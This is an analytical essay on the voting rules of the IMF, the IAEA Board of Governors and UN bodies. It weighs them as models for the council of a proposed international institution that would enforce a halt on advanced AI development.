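The Fund decides routine business by a majority of the votes cast. Its founding treaty, the Articles of Agreement, requires 70% of all votes to suspend a member's voting rights and to make some financial decisions, such as setting the interest rate on loans. Changing quotas or expelling a member requires 85%.

When a decision needs 85% of the votes, any group with more than 15% can block it. The United States has 16.49%, so it can block a decision that all 190 other members support. No other member can do this alone, although the large European members can do it together. To block a decision that needs 70%, the United States would need allies with about another 13.5%, which is more than Japan and China have combined. The other members could therefore, in principle, suspend American voting rights, which takes 70%, but could not expel the United States,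 which takes 85%.

Amending the Fund's treaty requires 85% of the votes and the support of three fifths of the members, each counting once. With 191 members, any 77 could block an amendment, even though the 77 smallest have, by a rough estimate, only about 4% of the votes. Expelling a member requires 85% of the votes and more than half of the members, so 96 small states could block an expulsion.

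An Executive Board of 25 directors makes most decisions. The United States and China each have their own director, but Ethiopia shares one with 16 other African countries, including Kenya, Uganda and the Democratic Republic of Congo. According to Yaregal, the whole group has 1.40% of the votes. The director casts these as a single block, so a government that disagrees with its group cannot vote separately. In *Governance Reform of the Bretton Woods Institutions*, Nordquist and Christoph (2024) argue that the board rarely hears the views of poor countries, because a rich country or the strongest of the poorer ones usually speaks for the group.

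Shared seats do make it easier to reach decisions, since 25 people can meet several times a week, which would be impossible for 191. A halt institution that had to approve inspections at short notice would probably need a similar arrangement. But the 17 African governments together have less than a tenth as many votes as the United States, so they change few results even when they all agree.

### Why weaker states accepted unequal votes

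When governments negotiated the Fund's constitution at Bretton Woods in 1944, the Western powers claimed more votes for themselves. Weaker states feared that others would later change policy at their expense. According to Daßler and colleagues, the powerful states addressed this fear with an exit clause because the Fund could not stabilise world finance without broad membership. An adviser to the US State Department wrote that the possibility of withdrawal "acts as a brake upon any inclination they might have" to use their votes without restraint.

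The adviser worked for the state with the most votes, so this is evidence of how Washington justified the arrangement rather than of what small states thought. But Daßler and his co-authors found a pattern across many organisations that fits the adviser's argument. Exit clauses appear in 77% of founding treaties with weighted votes, 57% of those with one vote per state and majority rule, and 41% of those that require unanimity, where every state already has a veto.

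Each member of the Fund also has one individual veto, over changes to its own quota. This protects even the Marshall Islands from losing votes it already has, but not from dilution. If other members' quotas grow and a small state's does not, its share of the vote falls even though its number of votes stays the same.

The founders gave each member 250 basic votes, which together came to about 11% of all votes. That number stayed fixed for decades while quotas grew, so the basic votes shrank to around 2% of the total. In 2008 the members agreed to fix the percentage instead of the number, so basic votes now rise automatically when quotas do. In 2013 Tuvalu had 755 votes, of which 737 were basic. Every member now has 1,452 basic votes.

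A halt institution could easily copy this second method. If non-leading states received some equal votes, the treaty would need to define them as a percentage of all votes, because a fixed number would shrink as a share of the total when the weighted votes grew. A halt institution could hardly copy the Fund's exit clause, so weak states could reasonably ask for more than 5.5% of the votes in return for giving up the right to leave.

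### Two reforms that waited for Washington

Colodenco and colleagues calculate that emerging and developing economies produce 60% of world output and have 40% of the Fund's votes. China produces over 18% of world output and has 6.08% of the votes, while Japan produces 3.5% and has 6.14%. These output figures use purchasing power parity, which makes poorer economies look larger. At market exchange rates the gap is smaller, and Nordquist and Christoph find that the poorest countries have more votes than their share of output would give them. But low-income countries have about 9% of the world's people and only 1 to 2% of the votes in the Fund and the World Bank.

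Members last agreed to shift quota shares in December 2010. The agreement doubled total quotas, moved some of them towards faster-growing economies and came with an amendment on how members choose directors. The amendment needed acceptance by three fifths of the members and 85% of the votes. The IMF's *Acceptances of the Proposed Amendment of the Articles of Agreement* (2017) lists 149 members with 94.04% of the votes as having accepted by 21 January 2016. The United States had 16.74%, so the other 148 had 77.30%, well below the 85% required. The US Congress had approved the package only in December 2015, and the amendment took effect on 26 January 2016, more than five years after members agreed it.

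The delay resulted partly from how the members put the package together. The quota increase alone required the consent of members with 70% of quotas, a threshold the others could have met without the United States. But the members had made the increase conditional on the amendment, so the United States, which could veto the amendment, could also block the money and the new shares.

A quota review that ended in 2020 made no changes. In December 2023 the members agreed to raise all quotas by 50%, or SDR 238.6 billion in total (IMF, 2023). Because every quota would rise by the same percentage, no member's share would change. According to Context.ph, the Fund said many members would have supported changing shares at the same time.

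Even this increase is still awaiting enough members' consent. This time the members set the threshold at 85% of quotas, so the United States, with 17.42%, can block the increase alone. The IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025) reports that 132 members with 72.78% of quotas had consented by late October 2025, up from 42 members with 36.65% a year earlier. The United States had not consented, and doing so would have brought the total to 90.2%. The increase also required lenders to a separate credit facility to agree to reduce that facility, and only two of the 40 had not agreed, including the United States.

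Another 58 members, all smaller, had not consented by then either, and three of these, Afghanistan, Myanmar and Venezuela, were unable to. But the 58 together held less than 10% of quotas, so they could not have stopped the increase if the United States had agreed to it. In May 2026 the Executive Board moved the deadline again, to 15 November 2026, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2026). *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in October that the administration was still seeking congressional approval.

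So far the delay has done limited damage to lending, because the Fund covered the gap by extending temporary loans from its members. A halt institution might have no such substitute. If a legislature in one leading state took two years to approve a lower cap on computing power, developers could keep training under the old cap in the meantime, with steadily better algorithms. A treaty could reduce this risk by letting the institution change technical limits without ratification, if the leading states agreed to that at the start.

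### Principles in place of a formula

When members agreed the 2023 increase, they asked the Executive Board to propose ways by June 2025 to shift shares among them, possibly with a new formula. In April 2025 the Fund's ministerial steering committee postponed the work until the following spring and asked only for general principles. The Bretton Woods Project (2025), a group that monitors the Fund and often criticizes it, called this a downgrade.

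The board completed the Diriyah Guiding Principles in April 2026. Under the principles (IMF, 2026), changes in quotas should better reflect members' positions in the world economy, protect the shares of the poorest members, and avoid "excessive change" in any member's share in a single review. The principles contain no numbers and no new formula, although members have agreed to work on a formula. The last of the eight principles asks all members to carry out agreed reforms in a timely manner. By then, the United States had gone more than two years without ratifying the 2023 quota increase.

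The G-24 (2026), a group through which developing countries coordinate their positions on the Fund, still welcomed the principles as an important milestone and asked for progress in the next review, which is due to end in 2028. Bessent said in October that any change in shares should follow members' relative position in the world economy and a new formula. A few days later, The Rio Times' *Ethiopia May Gain Voice in IMF Quota Reform* (2026) reported that the Fund was exploring a formula that could raise Ethiopia's share, while the G-24 wanted protection for small members.

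Members find it hard to agree on a formula because the United States could veto the results of the existing one. If the Fund applied it strictly to all quotas, the American share of votes would fall to 13.99%, below the 15% needed for a veto, and the Chinese share would rise to 13.84%. Many of the poorest members would also lose votes because their economies have grown slowly.

Hirschel-Burns and Zucker-Marques therefore look for a formula that Washington might accept. Their formula counts only GDP (85%) and variability (15%), with a stronger compression factor of 0.903. It would keep the United States above 15% and China below it, and raise the quota share of developing economies other than China from 32.0% to 36.2%. They also consider raising the basic votes, and find that these could make up at most 14.3% of all votes without ending the American veto. At that level, the United States would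 hold 17.42% of the remaining 85.7% of votes, or 14.93% of the total, and its equal share of the basic votes would add 0.07%, bringing it to almost exactly 15%.

In these proposals, the researchers started from the veto and worked backwards to a formula, which shows how much one blocking threshold can shape a reform. Colodenco and her co-authors quote the economist Paulo Nogueira Batista, a former director at the Fund, who wrote that "veto power is used to protect veto power."

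A common worry about a halt institution is that many small members would keep it from acting. In the Fund, the largest member has held up both of the last two reforms that the members agreed. Small states had one real opportunity to obstruct, since 77 of them could have blocked the 2010 amendment by number alone, but they had little reason to do so because most of them favoured the reform. The record is therefore good evidence about large members with a veto, but weaker evidence about how small members would behave if a decision went against them. It also doesn't cover anything as urgent or hostile as an inspection.

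### What a halt institution could weigh

The Fund bases votes on economic weight because its members contribute money, and larger economies can contribute more. Members of a halt would contribute other things. The leading states would give up advanced AI development, supply-chain states would control deliveries, and every state would have to keep violators off its territory. No single number measures all these contributions, and each obvious candidate favours a different group of states.

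Computing power is the closest equivalent to a quota, since the treaty would limit it and inspectors would count it anyway. But it is far more concentrated than wealth. Pilz and colleagues found that the United States has 75% of AI supercomputer performance and China 15%. The next table shows how votes would be divided if a halt institution split 5.502% of them equally among members, as the Fund does, and allocated the rest in proportion to these shares. It compares the result with the Fund's present votes and with a division by population, assuming the same 191 members.

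| Basis of the weighted votes | United States | China | All others | Who could block alone at 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMF quotas | 16.5% | 6.1% | 77.4% | United States |
| Computing power | 70.9% | 14.2% | 14.9% | United States |
| Population | 4% | 16% | 80% | China, India |

With votes based on computing power, the United States alone could take any decision that needed 70%. Under the Fund's rules, that would include suspending China's voting rights. The United States and China together could take any decision that needed 85%, and the other 189 members, with 14.9%, would fall just short of a blocking minority. The data are too rough for the decimals to be reliable, but no plausible correction would make the result acceptable to China or anyone else.

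A stronger compression factor would change the distribution of votes more than better data would. If 20 states shared the remaining tenth of computing power equally, the Fund's exponent of 0.95 would still give the United States 72% of the weighted votes. An exponent of 0.5, which means taking square roots, would give it 32%, China 15% and the 20 other states a combined 53%. Negotiators who agreed to count computing power could therefore still spend most of their time arguing about the exponent.

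Allocating votes by chip output would favour states in the chip supply chain, but that output is awkward to count. Beijing would claim Taiwan's votes or refuse to recognise them. South Korea would do well, but the Netherlands would gain little unless the formula also counted chipmaking equipment. Most other non-leading states would get only the equal votes given to every member.

Weighting votes by money would be simple and might attract rich countries without much AI, such as Norway or Saudi Arabia. But inspectors cost very little compared with the hundreds of billions the Fund holds, so a wealthy government could buy a large block of votes for less than the price of one data centre. The Fund's experience also suggests keeping votes separate from other benefits. A quota determines a member's contributions, borrowing and votes together, so members cannot settle one of these without reopening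 the others. Colodenco and her co-authors suggest that the Fund consider separating them.

Population is the best basis for votes if they should follow the number of people a decision affects. It also changes slowly and is difficult to inflate. But at an 85% threshold it would give China and India a veto each and leave the United States without one, and the United States would be very unlikely to join on those terms. Some of the governments with the most votes would also be ones their citizens cannot vote out.

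### Rewarding the states under restraint

The main objection to basing votes on computing power is that the states facing the most restraint would have the most votes on how strict it should be. A government that expected a treaty would also have a reason to build data centres before the talks to gain votes, and to keep old chips running afterwards to preserve them.

Nordquist and Christoph see a similar problem in the Fund's decisions on climate finance. Small island states emit very little and may lose their territory to the sea, while the largest emitters hold far more of the votes. Nordquist and Christoph propose that such decisions require both 55% of the ordinary votes and 65% of the votes of the lowest emitters.

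The best reply in favor of weighting votes by computing power is that a halt depends most on the states it restrains. They would give up the most, and they could end the halt by leaving it. The Fund gave its richest members the most votes for the same reason, since it could not do without their money. A treaty could also remove much of the perverse incentive by counting only the computing power that a state had declared and opened to inspectors, as it stood on a date before negotiations began. States would then gain no votes by building more and would lose votes by hiding chips, though the leaders would still start with a large advantage.

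That reply justifies extra weight for the leading states, but hardly 71%. Adding a second majority, as Nordquist and Christoph suggest, would help with only some decisions. If loosening the halt required 55% of the weighted votes and 65% of the votes of states with the least computing power, the United States could meet the first requirement alone but would still need the support of most of those states. The second majority would not help the other members approve an inspection in Texas that the United States opposed, because together they would have only 29% of the weighted votes. They could reach 55% without the United States only if its share were no more than 45%, and Intelsat's later cap of 40% would meet that condition.

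Any set of weights would also need revising, probably sooner than the Fund's. The Articles require a review at least every five years, but the members may end one without changing anything, and a change needs the consent of a state that might lose by it. Nordquist and Christoph recommend small, automatic adjustments by a fixed rule, with independent researchers checking the data. A halt treaty could let these adjustments take effect unless a set majority of the members voted to stop them. A state with 16% of the votes could then not prevent the loss of its veto on its own. The leading states would be most likely to accept such a clause at the beginning, before anyone knew whose share would fall.

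## The IAEA Board of Governors: seats reserved for the technically advanced

The IMF gives its most important members more votes. Forethought lists an alternative, taken from a 1980 article by Zamora, in which an organisation gives important states secure seats on its executive council but keeps every vote equal. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has worked this way since 1957. Its inspectors check that governments do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons, which is probably the closest existing job to policing a halt. Its 35-member Board of Governors decides whether a government has broken its obligations.

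### How the Board fills 35 seats

Article VI of the IAEA's Statute, its founding treaty, creates two kinds of Board seat, designated and elected. Each year the outgoing Board designates the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", which includes producing source materials, chiefly uranium. The Statute divides the world into eight areas: North America; Latin America; Western Europe; Eastern Europe; Africa; the Middle East and South Asia; South East Asia and the Pacific; and the Far East. If none of the ten comes from an area, the Board adds that area's most advanced member. Three areas currently need such a seat, so there are 13 designated members.

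The General Conference, where each of the roughly 180 members has one vote, elects the other 22 for two-year terms. Latin America gets five of these seats, Western Europe and Africa four each, Eastern Europe three, the Middle East and South Asia two together, the Far East one, and South East Asia and the Pacific one together. North America gets none. The last two seats rotate among areas in Asia, the Pacific and Africa. Most elected members have to step down after one term, whereas the Board can designate the same state every year for decades.

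Every Board member has one vote, and none has a veto. Most decisions need a simple majority of the members present and voting, and abstentions do not count as votes. The budget and the choice of a Director General need a two-thirds majority, according to Forethought.

| Decision | What it takes | Smallest group that can stop it, if all 35 take part |
|---|---|---|
| Find a breach and report it | More than half of the votes cast | 18 members |
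| Set the budget | Two thirds of the votes cast | 12 members |
| Hold a meeting | 24 members present | 12 members, by staying away |

The 22 elected members could outvote the 13 designated members on a breach, but they could not hold the meeting unless at least two designated members attended. The United States and China together have two of the 35 votes and cannot block anything without other members' votes.

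Routine inspections need no vote. Under Article XII, inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. The Board therefore usually votes on inspectors' findings and rarely on whether to allow an inspection. A halt institution could likewise inspect declared data centres without a vote. Inspecting suspected secret sites would still require a decision, and the council of the Chemical Weapons Convention has its own voting rule for such cases.

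### Bargaining over the formula

Governments negotiated the Statute between 1954 and 1956, and the Board's membership was among their most bitter disputes. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) reconstructs the dispute from the agency's archives. In 1955 the United States circulated a draft that gave the Board 16 seats: five for the main contributors of technical assistance and nuclear material, five for other principal producers of that material, and six for elected members. Israel complained that no other major organisation used "so tortuous a method". Burma feared that the producers' seats would lead to a monopoly, and Egypt wanted any state that claimed superiority in atomic energy to prove it.

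India was one of twelve states that met in Washington in 1956 to revise the draft statute. Its delegate warned that a few industrial countries would probably dominate the Board and so produce "a colonial situation as bad or worse than any" before it. India was also the first to propose eight regions, and the negotiators adopted its list with small changes. India was far behind the five global leaders of the time (the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and Canada), but it gained a designated seat as the most advanced state in South Asia. The same rule would help a state such as Brazil in a halt institution, since it would only need to lead its own region.

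Belgium's delegate argued that the agency could not exist without the producers of source materials, who should therefore have seats as a right. Belgium was a leading producer because of the mines in its colony, the Congo. The final text gave the Board 23 members and reserved two seats for Belgium, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Portugal, with two of the four serving one year and the other two the next. A third seat went to a supplier of technical assistance.

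These producers' seats are the nearest precedent for reserving seats for supply-chain states, but an amendment abolished them in 1973. One weakness was that the Statute named four countries and did not define a producer, so the seats could not pass to other countries when uranium mining moved. By 1977 Niger was arguing that it would be absurd if Africa, the Middle East and South Asia, home to the principal producers, could not make themselves heard on the Board.

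A halt treaty that named the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea might become outdated in the same way if another country learned to make lithography machines. The treaty could instead reserve seats for the members whose exports matter most to advanced chips, but someone would have to measure how much they matter. It could also follow the present Statute, which counts the production of source materials towards being "most advanced" and so needs no separate category for producers.

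African states had a different problem because they depended on an unwritten promise. According to South Africa's delegate, the Washington negotiators understood that Africa and the Middle East would get one of the three elected seats not tied to a region. The General Conference did not elect the region's candidate for that seat in 1957. In 1961 it approved more seats for the region by acclamation, but at the same session it again failed to elect an African state. The Board then let Ghana and Tunisia take part without a vote, which some members called "second-class membership". The region did not get three guaranteed elected seats until 1963, when the amendment took effect. MIRI's two-state council would offer every other party much the same status that Ghana and Tunisia had, and only by invitation.

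### The enlargement that has waited since 1999

In 1957, 23 of the agency's 60 members sat on the Board. Today 35 of about 180 do. African and Asian states began asking for more elected seats in 1977, and for two decades the usual response was more consultations. The members evidently found it easier to make room for one powerful state than for several weak ones. When China joined in 1984, the Board agreed unanimously, without discussion, to recommend another designated seat, and China took it that year.

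In October 1999 the General Conference approved a Board of 43, with 18 designated and 25 elected members. The amendment is still not in force because two thirds of the agency's members must accept it, and by 2025 only 68 of the required 120 had. The requirement rises as new states join, and was 96 in 2007. By Mayhew's figures, eight states accepted the amendment between 2017 and 2025. At that pace, the remaining 52 acceptances would take about half a century.

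The amendment also requires a list assigning every member to one of the eight areas. Both the Board and the General Conference must approve the list by 90% of the votes, so four members of the present Board could block it. This threshold protects Arab governments, which did not want Israel placed in the Middle East and South Asia group before a peace settlement. No list has been adopted, and twelve members still belong to no area, so they cannot stand for election. Kazakhstan spent about three decades in that position before the Far East group admitted it in late 2025. Most of the twelve have not accepted the amendment, although it is meant to help them.

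The larger Board stalled because many governments never completed the paperwork and a dispute about one country's region became tied to the number of seats, not because a great power vetoed it. A halt treaty could avoid some of these problems by assigning every state to a group from the start and letting the council grow with the membership, as Spain proposed for the IAEA in 1982. The United States objected in the 1980s that a Board of 44 would have more trouble reaching consensus. That objection has some merit if members try to decide everything by consensus, but less if they are willing to vote.

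### The Board's votes on Iran

Iran has been the Board's hardest case for more than twenty years, and the members have repeatedly been willing to vote on it.

| Date | For–against–abstaining | Decision | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2006 | 27–3–5 | Report Iran to the UN Security Council | The Security Council demanded that Iran stop some nuclear work, then imposed sanctions |
| June 2025 | 19–3–11 | Find Iran in non-compliance | Israel attacked the next day, and Iran suspended cooperation |
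| November 2025 | 19–3–12 | Demand access and an account of enriched uranium | Iran kept inspectors out of the bombed sites |
| September 2026 | 23–3–8 | Report Iran to the Security Council again | No penalty is likely, because Russia and China can veto it |

In 2006 Russia, China, India, Brazil and Egypt voted to report Iran to the UN Security Council. Only Cuba, Syria and Venezuela opposed it, while Algeria, Belarus, Indonesia, Libya and South Africa abstained. Russia and China have since changed sides. They voted against the June 2025 resolution with Burkina Faso and against the November 2025 resolution with Niger. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) lists Russia, China and Niger as the opponents in the September 2026 vote.

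The Board also passed a resolution in June 2026 that again demanded access and an account of the uranium but did not make a referral, according to the Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (2026).

Because the United States and China voted on opposite sides in 2025 and 2026, other states decided the results. They supplied 18 of the 19 votes in favour in each of the 2025 decisions listed above, and 22 of the 23 in September 2026. This resembles the earlier example in which C decides every question on which A and B disagree. The referral also needed the votes of elected members. Russia and China hold designated seats, so at most 11 designated members can have supported it, and at least 12 of the 23 votes came from elected ones. However, many of these states are American allies and were voting against a government that the United States also wanted to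 punish, so their votes are weaker evidence of what they would do if the United States were the accused.

The results also depend on the Statute excluding abstentions from the count. In September 2026, 23 of the 26 votes cast were in favour, or 88%. If the Statute had required two thirds of all 35 members, the resolution would have needed 24 votes and failed by one. Both 2025 resolutions would have failed by five. Counting only votes cast lets a hesitant government stay neutral without helping the accused, which could be valuable to small states under pressure from both leaders.

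The quorum is a less obvious weakness. Liechtenstein (2026), in *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council*, reported that one member could not vote in September because it was behind on its payments. That member, the three opponents and the eight abstainers totalled 12, exactly enough to prevent a meeting by staying away, but they attended. A halt institution could hardly rely on such members attending if a leading state organised a boycott, so it would need a lower quorum or a rule that deliberate absence does not stop a vote.

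The Board has been slower than its simple majority rule would allow. It found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 and reported it to the Security Council over four months later. After its second finding, in June 2025, the Board took 15 months to refer Iran. The Statute requires the Board to report non-compliance but gives no deadline. A developer could finish a training run in much less time than the Board took, so a halt treaty would need to set a deadline.

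### Finding a breach and punishing one

The Board's authority to find a breach is much stronger than its authority to punish one. The Board can suspend the agency's assistance and ask for materials and equipment back. On the Board's recommendation, the General Conference can also suspend a persistent violator's membership rights by a two-thirds vote. These penalties would not deter a government determined to build a bomb. In a 2025 volume of workshop papers from the IAI, an Italian international affairs institute, Sogol Edriss Abadi observes that the agency can detect and report non-compliance but cannot enforce a correction. Economic sanctions are a matter for the Security Council, where each of the five permanent members has a veto.

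This explains most of the difference between 2006 and 2026. The Board reported Iran to the Security Council both times, but in 2006 Russia and China were willing to let the Council act. In September 2026 they joined Iran in a statement that the referral "lacks a legal basis". If the United States or China broke a halt, it could use its own veto to block action by the Council.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included a way around the veto. Under the deal and the Security Council resolution that endorsed it, any participant could notify the Council of significant non-compliance. All the old sanctions would then return unless the Council voted within 30 days to continue sanctions relief. Abadi notes that people often call this a "reverse veto". It is a reversed vote, in which an action goes ahead unless a set majority stops it. France, Germany and the United Kingdom started the process on 28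 August 2025. Russia and China called the move invalid, but they could not use their vetoes to block the sanctions. Only a new resolution could do that, and France or the United Kingdom could veto one.

The sanctions returned, but the inspectors did not get what they needed. Iran had signed a new arrangement for inspections in Cairo on 9 September and stopped carrying it out after the three governments acted. A halt treaty with automatic penalties could have the same problem, because a state that has already been penalized has less reason to let inspectors in unless cooperating would end the penalty.

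Some members of a halt council might also abstain despite strong evidence of a breach because they feared what another government would do with the finding. In June 2025, Israel struck Iranian nuclear sites the day after the Board's finding, according to Geo News' *IAEA escalates Iran nuclear dispute with first Security Council referral* (2026). The timing does not prove that the vote caused the attack, which must have taken far longer than a day to prepare. But council members would remember it, particularly if the treaty allowed military strikes as a last resort, as MIRI's draft does.

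Liechtenstein reported that Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, accused the agency's Western members of attacking the sites and then using the disruption as a pretext for the referral. Iran's ambassador said the strikes had made safe access impossible. Whoever is right, the agency still cannot verify what became of the 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched close to weapons grade that it estimated Iran had, and a majority vote of the Board cannot restore that knowledge.

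### Equal votes under unequal duties

Many governments object more to the rules the Board applies than to the Board itself. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) of 1968 allows five states to have nuclear weapons and forbids all its other members to acquire them. Those other members must accept safeguards, the agency's system of checks, on all their peaceful nuclear activities, while the five have no equivalent duty. In return, the five promised to work towards disarmament. Agata Bidas, in the same IAI volume, traces the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons to their failure to fully keep that promise. Iran has also complained about the Board itself, where it says technically advanced states enjoy "self-perpetuating, quasi-permanent membership".

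Defenders of the system can point out that the five recognised nuclear-weapon states have only five of the Board's 35 votes, so the others can find a state in breach, choose the Director General and set the budget even if all five object. Very few poor countries have comparable power in the IMF. Any member in an area group also has some chance of a seat, though it may wait many years.

This answers Iran's complaint better than it answers the objection to the NPT. The Board votes on how to apply the rules, but which states must obey them was already fixed in the NPT. A Board majority cannot order an inspection of an American weapons laboratory or set a date for Chinese disarmament. The Board has never found one of the five nuclear-weapon states in breach of safeguards, so its record is little help in predicting whether 18 members would vote against a leading state.

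A halt treaty could create the same double standard by exempting military laboratories, or by letting leading states keep using models that nobody else may build. Equal votes on the council would do little about either. Non-leading states would therefore benefit from settling who is subject to inspection before they bargain over seats.

### Other councils with seats for important states

Several older organisations also reserve seats for states that are important in their field, but they differ on who decides which states qualify. The International Labour Organization (ILO) gives 10 of the 28 government seats on its Governing Body to states of "chief industrial importance", which the Governing Body itself selects. A 1986 amendment would abolish these seats, but at least five of the ten states that hold them must ratify it, and nearly forty years later it had not taken effect.

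The full assembly of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) elects its 36-member council every three years. Some seats are for states important in air transport, some for those that contribute most to air navigation facilities, and the rest for regional representation. The assembly can turn down a state that plainly qualifies, and in 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine, it did not re-elect Russia. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) has separate groups of council seats for the largest providers of shipping and the states with the most seaborne trade. A halt institution could similarly have separate seats for states that develop AI and states that supply chips.

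### Who would be most advanced in AI?

The IAEA's members have never agreed on how to measure "most advanced". In 1988 a working group tried apportioning seats by six factors, including population, nuclear power and financial contributions, and concluded that no single factor was adequate. In the 1990s an expert group found fair support for a list of criteria but could not agree on how to weight them. The Board therefore relies on custom and political judgement. In 1977 it gave South Africa's designated seat to Egypt, although South Africa, then under apartheid, had the more advanced nuclear industry.

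The United States and China would qualify in AI by any measure. Choosing the next eight would be harder, because all other states together hold only about a tenth of the computing power that Pilz and colleagues counted, so small differences would decide who got a seat. Counting developers would favour France, Canada and the United Kingdom, the homes of Mistral, Cohere and Google DeepMind. Counting data centres would favour hosts such as the United Arab Emirates, even if foreign companies used most of the chips. Counting the production of chips and chipmaking equipment, as the Statute counts uranium production, would bring in the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

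One plausible list of ten would be the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Canada, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Using the IAEA's areas, the regional rule might then add Brazil, South Africa, Singapore and Russia. Non-leading states would hold 12 of these 14 designated seats, but seven of those states are treaty allies of the United States, so China would probably object to the list. The Soviet Union made a similar complaint in 1961, when it objected to an "automatic voting majority" for the West and proposed giving a third of the Board each to socialist, capitalist and neutral states. A halt council would need enough elected members to prevent either leader's supporters from holding a majority.

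Someone would also have to choose the first members of a halt institution's board. The IAEA gave this task to a preparatory commission of 18 states, 12 of which had negotiated the draft, and each Board has since designated its successors. This is convenient, but it makes Iran's charge that the Board perpetuates itself hard to dismiss. In a halt institution, technical staff could publish the figures and a conference of all members could confirm the designations. The two leading states might still need guaranteed seats, because they might leave the halt if the conference could reject them, as ICAO's assembly rejected Russia.

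Designating members for these seats every year would probably be too frequent. The IAEA was founded partly to spread nuclear technology, so it could reward progress without contradicting itself, but a halt institution that rewarded progress would encourage members to develop what it was trying to restrain. Reviewing the seats every three years, as ICAO does, would reduce rivalry for them. So would the cut-off date suggested earlier for votes based on computing power. States could also earn credit for chip supplies they had placed under control.

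## The United Nations: one state, one vote, and the rule of consensus

Votes on the IAEA Board are equal, but only 35 states sit on it at any time. In the General Assembly of the United Nations (UN), each of the 193 member states has a seat and one vote. Governments that ask for an equal say over AI often have this model in mind.

People use "one state, one vote" to describe both majority rule and consensus. Under majority rule, any 97 of the 193 members can outvote the other 96, and the United States has one vote, the same as Tuvalu. Under consensus, both have a veto, but the United States can use its veto far more easily because it would suffer less from angering the other 192 governments.

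### How the General Assembly votes

Under the UN Charter, important questions need two thirds of the votes. These include the budget, the admission or expulsion of members, and recommendations on peace and security. Most other questions need a simple majority. As on the IAEA Board, abstentions do not count as votes.

The Assembly also adopts many resolutions without a vote, but this is only a custom. A member that objects can ask for a recorded vote, and then the majority decides.

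A two-thirds majority can represent a small share of the world's people. If all 193 members vote, it takes 129 votes. By UN estimates for 2024, the 129 least populous members, each with fewer than 20 million people, have about 700 million people between them, or 9% of the world's 8.2 billion. The other 64 members have about 7.4 billion. The next table gives rough figures for this and two other cases.

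| Group, if all 193 members vote | What it could do | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|
| The 129 smallest members | Adopt a decision that needs two thirds | About 9% |
| The 97 smallest members | Adopt a decision that needs a simple majority | About 3.5% |
| The 65 smallest members | Block a decision that needs two thirds | About 1% |

At the other end, just over half of humanity lives in seven countries (India, China, the United States, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil), which together have seven votes. Real votes are far from these extremes, because small states disagree with one another as much as large ones do. The 129 smallest, for example, include Cuba, Israel, Norway and Qatar.

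Large states can accept this system mainly because most Assembly resolutions are only recommendations. The Assembly can bind its members on internal matters, such as what each must pay, but it cannot order a government to admit inspectors. In March 2022 it demanded, by 141 votes to 5, that Russia withdraw from Ukraine, but Russia kept its forces there. Large states might be much less willing to accept equal votes in a halt institution, whose decisions they would have to obey.

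Large states have far more protection in the Security Council, which can bind all UN members on questions of peace and security. Each of its 15 members has one vote. A decision needs nine votes, and any of the five permanent members can veto it. Forethought attributes the veto to the insistence of the permanent members and the high majority to that of everyone else. Only 848 of the 32,768 possible coalitions can pass a decision, or less than 3%, compared with half under a simple majority. On the Banzhaf index, each permanent member has 16.7% of the power and each elected member 1.7%, although all their votes count the same. (This treats an abstention as a vote against. In practice a permanent member can abstain without blocking a decision.)

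### A ban without the nuclear powers

Majority rule allows weak states to write a treaty that strong ones oppose. In December 2016 the Assembly voted by 113 to 35, with 13 abstentions, to negotiate a ban on nuclear weapons. The negotiating conference could decide by vote, so no single state could block a treaty. On 7 July 2017 the conference adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons by 122 votes to 1, with the Netherlands voting against and Singapore abstaining. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away, as did nearly all their allies.

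The treaty took effect in 2021. Carlson and Tilemann (2025), in *Nuclear Arms Control in Crisis*, counted 74 parties and found that no nuclear-armed state supported it. At least 48 of the 122 states that voted for the treaty had therefore not joined it eight years after the vote, which suggests many governments found it easier to vote for a ban than to be bound by one. The two, both former Australian officials, also consider the treaty's safeguards provisions poorly drafted. They grant that its members have sent a powerful message, but do not expect the treaty by itself to lead to disarmament.

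Supporters of the nuclear weapons ban would say that this misses their purpose. Many of them never expected the nuclear powers to sign soon, and hoped to make nuclear weapons as disreputable as chemical ones over several decades. A halt to advanced AI development would have to take effect sooner. If most of the world banned the development of superintelligence and the two leading states continued it, the ban would have failed even if it had changed public opinion.

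States without nuclear weapons also had nothing that the nuclear powers needed for their arsenals, whereas supply-chain states control things that AI developers need. This makes a majority treaty more promising for AI, but three of those supply-chain states have stayed out of the nuclear ban. The Netherlands cast the only vote against it, and Japan and South Korea have not joined. Carlson and Tilemann explain that its members cannot accept the protection of an ally's nuclear weapons, on which both Asian countries rely. A government that depends on Washington for its defence might be just as reluctant to join a halt that Washington opposed, and a hundred votes from other states would not make up for losing these three suppliers.

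### When one objection is enough

The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva is the UN's standing forum for negotiating arms treaties. Its 65 members need consensus even to set the year's programme of work. It has not completed a treaty since the 1990s, and Carlson and Tilemann call it moribund. In 1996 India blocked the test ban treaty there. Australia took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. This got around the veto, but India did not join the treaty, and it is still not in force.

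The Conference's main unfinished task is a treaty to end the production of material for nuclear weapons. The United States and China held up its work for years by disputing whether to negotiate on space weapons too. Since 2009 the main obstacle has been Pakistan, which objects that a ban on new production would leave India with a larger existing stock. Many non-leading states could similarly object that a halt to AI development would preserve the leading states' advantage. If a halt institution required consensus, one government with this complaint could stop every decision until the others met its terms.

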